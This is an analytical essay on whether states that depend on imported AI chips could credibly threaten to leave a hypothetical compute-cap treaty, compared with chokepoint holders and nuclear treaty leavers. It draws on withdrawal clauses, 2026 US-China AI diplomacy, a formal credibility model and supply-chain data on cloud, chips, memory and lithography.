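# Who could credibly threaten to leave an AI treaty: chip-dependent states, chokepoint holders and the nuclear comparison

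## What an AI exit threat is and when others would believe it

Arms control treaties usually let their parties leave, and a state under pressure to comply can use that right to bargain. It makes an exit threat when it announces that it will withdraw unless the other parties drop a demand or ease enforcement. Researchers have proposed several agreements that would limit advanced AI, often by capping compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Under such an agreement, some parties would import almost all of their AI chips, while a few others would have legal power over the companies that supply the chips. This difference could affect whose threat to leave the other parties would believe.

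In a hypothetical case, twenty states have joined an agreement that caps the compute a developer may use in one training run. One of them buys its chips from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, and rents more computing capacity from American cloud companies. Inspectors ask for the power records of its newest data centre and for access to a hall where the defence ministry runs its own work. The government refuses. A week later, its foreign minister writes to the other nineteen governments that the inspections go beyond what the country agreed to and that it will give notice of withdrawal unless the inspections are eased.

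The nineteen must judge whether the minister means it. If he does, they may prefer to call the inspectors off, but every other party will then have learned that a threat to leave can stop an inspection. If he is bluffing, they can refuse and wait. One argument for refusing is that the threat is empty, because a country that left would lose its chips and its rented computing, and its government knows this. By the same argument, an American threat would be credible, because nobody could cut the United States off in the same way. A threat to leave a nuclear treaty would also be more credible, because a bomb programme depends less on goods that foreign suppliers can withhold.

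No binding treaty limits advanced AI today, so no government has threatened to leave one, and the evidence for and against the argument is indirect.

### The withdrawal clause

The minister in the example is threatening to do something lawful. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties begin, work and end, allows a party to leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit terms, Article 56 rules out unilateral withdrawal unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements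 to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a change might qualify under an AI agreement if it gives a state outside the agreement a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

Few governments would want their exit to depend on a dispute about Article 62, so drafters normally include a withdrawal clause. The wording in arms control treaties has hardly changed since the 1960s. A party may leave once it concludes that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its most important interests. It must give notice and usually state what those events are. Climate and naval treaties have required less justification for withdrawal but placed tighter restrictions on its timing.

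| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Parties that have given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | none needed | two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968) | extraordinary events | three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | extraordinary events | six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | extraordinary events | three months | none |
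| START (1991) | extraordinary events | six months | none |
| New START (2010) | extraordinary events | three months | none, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | none needed | one year, after three years in force | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | extraordinary events | twelve months | none |

Most of these terms appear in Finke's survey, although it gives six months for the NPT and Article X of that treaty sets three. Either period is short for a treaty. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement and notes that this would fall at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010. A party can therefore leave the NPT or the Biological Weapons Convention faster than it could leave most treaties on less dangerous subjects.

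The withdrawal wording in arms control treaties suits a government that wants to threaten to leave but would rather stay. The government decides for itself whether events have put its supreme interests at risk, and no court has to agree. Giving notice is a formal and alarming step, but the government loses nothing yet, because it remains a member until the notice runs out and can take the notice back, as North Korea did in 1993. Its statement of events can serve as a list of demands, and under the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention that statement goes to the United Nations Security Council.

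Leaving in proper form probably also makes punishment harder to organise. Every party has the right to withdraw after due notice, so some governments that would join sanctions against a state that cheated inside the agreement might hesitate to punish one that left. The other parties can still deny that the events were extraordinary or that the exit was valid, as many did when North Korea announced its final departure in 2003. The notice period gives suppliers time to prepare their response, but it also gives the leaver time to stockpile chips.

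Drafters could refuse to include such a clause, but states might then refuse to sign. Finke expects governments to insist on a plausible way out of an AI agreement especially, because their views on the technology's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most other subjects. A government that feels trapped may also cheat instead of leaving, and the other parties might find cheating harder to detect than a withdrawal notice.

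### Where AI diplomacy stands

In early December 2026 the minister has nothing to withdraw from yet. The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, are discussing risks and incidents, but not ceilings. They held a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks, describes that statement as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then, and says the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

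Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, two years after the last ones (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had adopted the term. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the deal from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, keeps to "artificial intelligence".

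The White House did not define an incident, so what would count as one remains unclear (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

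Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. This is the closest the two countries have come to a limit, but there is little public evidence for it. Bessent described it in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in it.

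In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The department could do this without a treaty violation because export controls rest on national law. A supplier state can therefore use them as easily against a state that leaves a treaty lawfully as against one that breaks it.

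The American government has also said that it does not want the talks to lead to anything binding. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump told the Shenzhen summit much the same, although accounts of his words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the adjective as "globalist", which would leave more room for national rules, though neither version leaves much room for a treaty.

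Other governments have gone somewhat further, but without the United States and China, the two that matter most. On 9 November, France gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and leaves the text open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatories promise early warning of serious incidents and a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. The developers among them also promise the means to shut their models down. The word "verification" appears only in the Dutch version, which includes it among urgent matters but does not settle who would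 verify what. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

The Paris Call has no withdrawal clause and hardly needs one. A government that left it, or left the US-China dialogue, would be no freer to act than before. Exit threats start to matter when an agreement stops a state from doing something it wants to do.

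### A test of credibility

Suppose, then, that a binding cap exists and the minister has sent his letter. Whether the others believe him should depend on his country's outside option, meaning what it can expect after leaving once the others have responded. Let S be the value to the country of staying and accepting the demand. Let E be the value of leaving if trade went on as before; E already allows for the chance that the other parties drop their own restraint once the agreement weakens. C is the loss from the others' response, above all from a cut-off, which means the denial of chips, chipmaking equipment, servicing, cloud computing or access to AI models. Finally, p is the chance that the others carry the response out. The threat is credible if

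E − pC > S

The numbers below only illustrate how the parts of the test interact. They have no unit and don't come from data. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. The chokepoint holder in the table is a state with legal power over a chokepoint.

| State | S | E | C | p | Value of leaving, E − pC | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
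| Dependent state, cut-off likely | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.8 | 28 | bluff |
| Dependent state, cut-off unlikely | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.2 | 52 | credible |
| Chokepoint holder | 50 | 70 | 10 | 0.5 | 65 | credible |
| State already under embargo | 20 | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 26 | credible |

The dependent state would gain 10 by leaving if its supplies continued, and it would lose 40 if the suppliers cut it off. Its choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to a cut-off. The tipping point is (E − S)/C, which here is 10/40, or 0.25. The other parties can therefore keep the state in the treaty by convincing it that the chance of a cut-off is above one in four, even if it still thinks a cut-off is unlikely.

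The value of p does not affect the chokepoint holder's choice. It gains 20 by leaving and can lose at most 10, so even a certain response would not keep it in the treaty. This is also true of the state under embargo, which is worse off on every count but has already suffered most of what its suppliers could do to it. Even if it were sure of a further cut-off, it would get 25 by leaving and 20 by staying.

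S, the value of staying, depends on what the others demand. When p is 0.8, leaving is worth 28 to the dependent state, so it will accept an inspection that leaves S at 50, 40 or even 30. A demand that pushed S down to 25 would make its threat to leave credible, even with no change in its supplies. Dependence therefore widens the range of demands a state will accept, but the range is still limited.

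The relevant p is the leaving government's own estimate of how likely suppliers are to stop selling. Suppliers know better than anyone whether they would stop, but they can't infer from this what the government expects. The government will leave if it wrongly thinks they will back down, and will stay if it wrongly fears a cut-off.

Credibility is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose the nineteen are confident that the minister's government puts p at 0.8, but can't tell whether it has secretly built up a stock of chips. With a stock, C might be 10 and leaving would yield 52, while without one, C is 40 and leaving yields 28. If the nineteen think the two cases are equally likely, they should give the threat a 50% chance of being real.

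A government whose threat fails the test can try to change the numbers. Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic work on the subject, observed that a threat typically commits someone to do what he would prefer not to do when the time came. The threatener therefore looks for ways to limit his own choices in advance. The minister's parliament could pass a law that requires withdrawal if the inspections continue, or the president could stake his reputation on withdrawing in a speech. Either step makes backing down more painful and so lowers S. To make the bluff in the table's first row credible, the step would have to lower S from 50 to below 28, and a speech is unlikely to lower it that much.

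Whether the others give way depends on how much they would lose if the state left, as well as on how likely they think it is to leave. Let L be that loss, q their estimate of the chance that the state would leave, and D what they would lose by conceding. They do better to concede if qL is greater than D. If q is 0.5 and D is 15, they do better to concede when L is 100, since qL is 50, but not when L is 20, since qL is 10. A small state with no notable AI developer might therefore win nothing with a sincere threat, because the others would lose little if it left. A state whose departure would wreck the agreement can win a modest concession even if the others see only a one-in-ten chance that it would leave, because qL may still be greater than D.

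### What dependence means

The first row of the table calls a state "dependent", which has to mean more than importing chips, since nearly every country does that and few of them are helpless. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which used Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe as a leading case, Albert Hirschman argued that a government's ability to stop trading gives it influence over any partner that would find the trade hard to do without. This influence comes from one side needing the trade more than the other. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two per cent of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria badly and Germany hardly at all.

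Hirschman considered trade shares, but also how much a country gained from the trade, how long and painful its search for other partners would be, and how strong an interest particular groups had in keeping the trade going. He was thinking mainly of exporters in the dependent country, who would press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer. With chips, the seller's shareholders and workers also lose from a cut-off, so some of the pressure falls on the seller's government, and this tends to lower p.

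*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, adds a distinction that matters even more here. *Sensitivity* is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before it changes its policies. *Vulnerability* is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adapt. In the book's example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their oil, and a price rise hurts both at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, only the second is highly vulnerable.

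The two books together give a workable definition of dependence. A state depends on its suppliers for compute if an interruption would hurt it much more than it would hurt them, and if much of that harm would remain after it had turned to other sellers, its own factories or its existing stock. Import figures show at most the state's sensitivity, which is the harm it would suffer before turning to those alternatives.

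Both kinds of cost enter C. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the minister's country looks eight years ahead. After a cut-off, it loses 10 a year for the three years it takes to find substitutes, then 2 a year for the remaining five because the substitutes are worse. C is then 40, as in the table. A country that could find the same substitutes within one year would lose 24, and its tipping point would rise from 0.25 to about 0.42. A country with no substitutes would lose 80, and its tipping point would fall to 0.125, although all three countries would look identical in the first month after the cut-off.

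China is hard to place on this scale. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. Bessent said that they were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own supply, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. If he is right on both counts, China's sensitivity to a further cut-off is falling because it buys so little, but its vulnerability still leaves it with worse or scarcer chips. That would put it somewhere between the dependent state and the state under embargo. But Bessent was defending his government's export policy and had reason to describe the gap as wide.

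### The dependence argument

The case for disbelieving the minister can now take an exact form.

1. A state's exit threat is credible only if the state expects more from leaving, after the others have responded, than from staying and accepting the demand.
2. A cut-off would soon deprive a dependent state of what it needs.
3. The suppliers would impose the cut-off and sustain it.
4. Chokepoint holders that left would face no comparable penalty.
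5. States that left nuclear treaties, or threatened to, faced weaker supply penalties.

Therefore the exit threats of dependent states are less credible than those of chokepoint holders, and less credible than nuclear ones.

The premises rest on different kinds of support. The credibility test in premise 1 assumes that a state reasons as a single actor weighing gains and losses, and a cabinet that is afraid of looking weak may not behave that way. The speed and depth of the damage in premise 2 are inferred from facts about the chip industry, since no government has yet cut another off for leaving an AI agreement. The suppliers' resolve in premise 3 is a forecast. American export controls are some evidence for it, because they show that the United States will restrict sales to a rival for years, but they don't show that it would do the same to a friendly customer or that the other supplier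 states would join in. The claim about chokepoint holders is also an inference. Only the claim about nuclear leavers concerns past events, which historians can check.

The test multiplies p by C, so the argument fails if either is too low. If stockpiles cut C to 10, leaving is worth 52 to the dependent state even when a cut-off is likely. If irresolute suppliers bring p down to 0.2, leaving is also worth 52. Anyone who dismisses the minister's threat has to show both that the cut-off would happen and that it would hurt.

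Finke starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that no party to an agreement between China and the members of NATO could halt another's AI development alone. Only "minor material factors" would then bind the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be the damage that a violation would do to their reputation. C would be close to the size of that damage. Finke chooses a deliberately pessimistic assumption to see whether an agreement could survive it, and mentions a more favourable possibility in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can switch it off. The disagreement is therefore about what to assume, and Finke offers no evidence about supply chains. The analysis is still a useful warning that a great power with its own chip industry, even a poor one, may belong in a different category from a country that buys everything abroad.

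Dependence affects C and, through the suppliers' behaviour, p, but credibility also depends on E and S. The conclusion about credibility therefore holds only if dependent states and chokepoint holders have about as much to gain from leaving, which need not be true. If the minister's government believed that a neighbour was secretly breaking the cap, or that the forbidden capability would decide its next war, E might be 90 instead of 60. Leaving would then yield 58 even with a likely cut-off, against 50 for staying, and the threat would be credible despite the country's dependence. A leading state, one whose developers build the most capable AI, might find that the cap preserves its lead and have little wish to leave, whatever its suppliers could do.

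The same gap makes the nuclear comparison harder to interpret. Governments may have had good reason to believe nuclear exit threats, and the supply penalties may have been weak, without the weak penalties being what made the threats credible. A government that fears invasion may value a bomb so highly that it would leave the NPT under almost any penalty. In that case E made the threat credible, and we could learn little about chips from the comparison unless some government came to value advanced AI in the same way.

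## How fast a cut-off of chips, chipmaking machines and cloud computing would hurt

Premise 2 of the dependence argument is that a cut-off would soon deprive a dependent state of what it needs. Whether this is true depends on what the suppliers withhold. A government that rents its computing could lose it within hours, while one that owns its chips could keep using them for years, even if it never received another.

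A state that rents cloud computing loses it as soon as the supplier stops providing it. If the state has its own chips and chipmaking machines, it keeps them after a cut-off, unless someone can switch them off remotely, but it can't add to them or replace them as they wear out. In the credibility test, C (the loss from the others' response) therefore has one part that arrives within days and another that builds up over years.

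Cut-offs are feasible because there are so few suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024). By contrast, each of the dual-use goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

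### From the cloud back to the lithography machine

The table starts with the supplies a state would miss first. No state has yet lost the whole chain at once, so the delays are estimates based on how each step works and on a few past cases. American law covers many foreign goods made with American technology, so the United States has more power over the supplies in the lower rows than the third column suggests.

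| What the suppliers withhold | Main suppliers | Home governments | When the state would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | days to weeks |
| Rented cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States | days to weeks |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | months, when new data centres stay empty |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | about half a year, if the state designs its own chips |
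| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | one to two years, if the state has a stockpile |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | years for new machines, sooner for parts and servicing |

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July, about two weeks later. The damage from such a step need not last, because a government can download other models before it gives notice that it is leaving the treaty. Chinese developers tend to publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make up a trained system, and a downloaded model will run for as long as the state has chips to run it on. The state would still lose some quality, since the best American models cannot be downloaded.

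A state that rents its computing may not have those chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is not their share of the rental market, since they use much of the compute themselves, but anyone who wants to rent on a large scale will struggle to avoid them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, do not own the chips they use. A country could therefore have a leading AI company of its own whose training runs would stop if a foreign cloud company closed its account.

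A cloud cut-off can take effect quickly. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft had suspended the company's email and other online services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month. The suspended services were office software, which is easier to replace than a few thousand AI chips.

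Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Google's chips now ship in enough volume to be a real alternative, but a state that has fallen out with Washington would gain little by switching from one American company to another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which ships Google's chips, delivered the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about a third of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute.) The state would also be buying in a tight market, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes growing strain on the supply of chip components. Its existing data centres would keep running as before, and it would feel the loss when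 the next one was due to open and had no chips to install.

TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). Losing TSMC would differ from losing Nvidia only for a state with its own chip designers, not for one that buys finished chips. If TSMC refused new orders but completed those in progress, deliveries might continue for some months. *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. A government order to stop shipments would end deliveries without that delay.

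The best evidence on how long a cut-off takes to hurt comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to a processor and feed it data. American controls on HBM sales to China took effect around the start of 2025. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks in the last few months before that, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out during 2026. A few months' warning therefore gave Chinese chipmakers between one and two years of supply. A state that meant to leave a treaty could start stockpiling even before it gave notice, but sellers might stop shipping as soon as the notice arrived.

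Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on a chip, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells them. Losing access to new machines would hurt a factory only when it wanted to expand or move to smaller transistors. ASML has said that about 95% of the lithography systems it sold over three decades are still in use. But machines already in use need spare parts and visiting engineers, which suppliers can quickly withdraw. After new American export rules in October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, within days. Yangtze Memory is still in business four years later, although it could turn to Chinese toolmakers for some of its equipment and had no EUV machines to maintain.

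Cutting off lithography machines would be a weak penalty for most countries that threaten to leave the treaty. China has never received an EUV machine, so suppliers have already imposed most of this penalty on it. A cut-off would not hurt a country with no advanced chip factories.

### Two years after a cut-off

If a state keeps its chips but receives no more, its losses depend partly on how fast the chips wear out, and there are few good public figures on this. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unplanned interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributes about 59% of them to the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 10% of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, because many such faults need only a restart or a repair. Company accounts suggest shorter lives. In 2025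 Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years, and Amazon had just cut its period for some of them from six years to five, which implies writing off 17 to 20% a year. But accountants also write off working chips that are no longer profitable to run, and a state under embargo would keep using those.

An assumed loss of 15% a year lies between the two and probably overstates the state's losses somewhat. Suppose the state owns 1 million H100-equivalents when the cut-off begins and makes 200,000 a year at home. After one year it has 850,000 old ones and 200,000 new ones, or 1.05 million. After two years it has 85% of those plus another 200,000, or about 1.09 million. Suppose also that its rival starts with 5 million and multiplies its stock by 2.5 each year.

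The growth rate is at least realistic. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The installed stock can grow at a different rate from sales. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

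| Years after the cut-off | State that left | Rival that keeps growing | Ratio | Rival held at 5 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 million | 5.0 million | 1:5 | 5.0 million | 1:5 |
| 1 | 1.05 million | 12.5 million | 1:12 | 5.0 million | 1:4.8 |
| 2 | 1.09 million | 31.3 million | 1:29 | 5.0 million | 1:4.6 |

The state that left has slightly more compute after two years than when it started, so all the damage in the fourth column comes from the rival's growth. The final ratio depends much more on that growth than on the wear rate. It is 1:26 with wear of 10% a year and 1:31 with 20%, but it would be about 1:10 if the rival's stock grew by half each year and 1:50 if it grew at Stanford HAI's rate.

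That growth would depend on what the AI agreement limits. Under a cap on total compute, the rival stays at 5 million and the leaver does not fall behind. The leaver also gives up little, because its quota as a member would have kept it from buying many more chips. The minister's treaty caps only the compute in a single training run, so members can go on buying chips for everything else, and a state that left would fall behind as the fourth column shows. The tighter the limit on total compute, the less extra harm a chip embargo does to a state that leaves, as long as the other members keep to the agreement. If they dropped their restraint, the rival would start growing again.

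The slow part of the cut-off may also fail to prevent what the treaty forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. If a tenth of the leaver's million chips could work together at 40% of that speed, they would pass the limit in about seven hours. They would pass 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's figure for the largest runs up to 2024, in 29 days.

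Breakout time, the time a state needs after it stops complying to reach the capability that the agreement forbids, would be longer than this. The state would also need data and skilled staff, and would probably fail several times first. Passing a threshold would not put it level with the leaders either. Even so, a state with its own chips could finish a forbidden training run well before an embargo much reduced its stock of chips, while a state that rented its chips would lose access to them before the run was finished.

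The timing of losses also matters for C. In the earlier illustration, the minister's country lost most in the first years and less once it had found substitutes, whereas a state with a large stock of its own chips would lose almost nothing at first and more later. If that state's cabinet faces an election next spring or expects a war, it may give little weight to losses in the third year, and its threat to leave will then be more credible than if it weighed long-run losses fully.

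### Who owns the world's compute

Few states own anything like a million H100-equivalents. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new compute rose to 78%. China's share is closer to 18% when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because it relies more heavily on weak chips.

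China's share is slightly larger by other measures. In May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share of the performance of the world's large AI clusters at 15%, and the United States' at about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. All these figures come from Epoch AI's data, so they only weakly confirm one another. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use the same data, treat the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

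The world total is less certain. Stanford HAI puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres have 12 million, or about 27% of deployed compute, which implies a world total of roughly 44 million. Rapid growth between the two counts explains part of the difference. The later count also includes sites still under construction, which may explain more of it.

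Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total of about 2 million. The state in the worked example is therefore roughly like China with half the compute. The real gap in compute between the two leading countries was already wider than 1:5.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, so the year's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the high end of the estimate's range.

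Even that overstates what Huawei could make after a complete cut-off, because much of the 2026 output depends on foreign memory.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that Chinese companies can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

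The chips that need no foreign memory provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year. Three-quarters of them are the 950PR, whose slower memory suits it to processing a user's request but much less to generating the answer. Still, that supply exceeds the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents China would lose each year if its stock of 2 million wore out at the assumed 15%. On these numbers, China's stock would continue to grow slowly under a total embargo but fall further behind America's.

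The memory shortage should ease. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and perhaps 100,000 in 2028. Huawei could then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year using only Chinese HBM, though that would be just 1% of Nvidia's output, which will have grown greatly by then. Under very generous assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

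By that point the processors would hold Huawei back more than the memory. SMIC, the foundry that makes them, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose a single layer several times with older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips.

Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready until after 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Those dates may be consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, since a machine that makes its first working chips in 2030 would probably need a few more years before a factory could rely on it.

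Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is much more optimistic about the whole industry. It expects China to end its dependence on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and for the most advanced memory in 2028. It cites Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Revenue is an unreliable guide to computing power here, because Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips will pay well for weaker ones, and many of the chips sold in that period contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Futurum also accepts that SMIC has no way for now to make up for its lack of EUV machines.

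The disagreement is partly about what China would need to achieve. A state that wants to leave a treaty only has to make enough chips, of good enough quality, to get by without imports, and China could reach that point years before it matched Nvidia. Software could still be an obstacle. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on hand, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

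Smuggling also makes a cut-off hurt less. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Some of this smuggling probably runs through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). It is unclear how much of this trade would survive if more governments enforced a cut-off.

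### Four kinds of dependent state

Sorting states by the facilities on their territory can mislead. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared the positions of 47 countries and territories in the supply chain, and distinguished between having a company's headquarters and having its factory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing, while its own companies hold one position. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory proves government control. To judge a state's threat to leave the treaty, it also helps to ask what the state could still use a month after the cut-off and what it could replace within two years.

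After a further cut-off, **China** could still use nearly everything it owns and could replace some of it, but it would lose legal purchases of Nvidia's H200. It has been slow to take these up. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so these chips have roughly two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in a year. If Beijing could get them across the border before a cut-off, they would considerably reduce the harm in the first year.

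The suppliers also have some penalties they have not yet used. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor on another. Most of the bonding machines for this come from European companies and fall outside American export controls. Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker, in the last quarter of 2025. Losing these machines would hurt China, but mostly after 2030, when the first stacked Ascend chip is due. A wider break in trade would hurt much more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of all semiconductors, not just those used for AI.

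**The Gulf states** are rich importers with almost no chip industry of their own. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes a May 2025 deal with Washington that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those chips matched the average one Nvidia sells in 2026, a year's imports would provide nearly 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, as much as China's whole stock at the end of 2025. But Reuters reported when the deal was made that a preliminary version reserved only a fifth of the chips for the Emirati company G42 and left the rest to American companies operating in the country.

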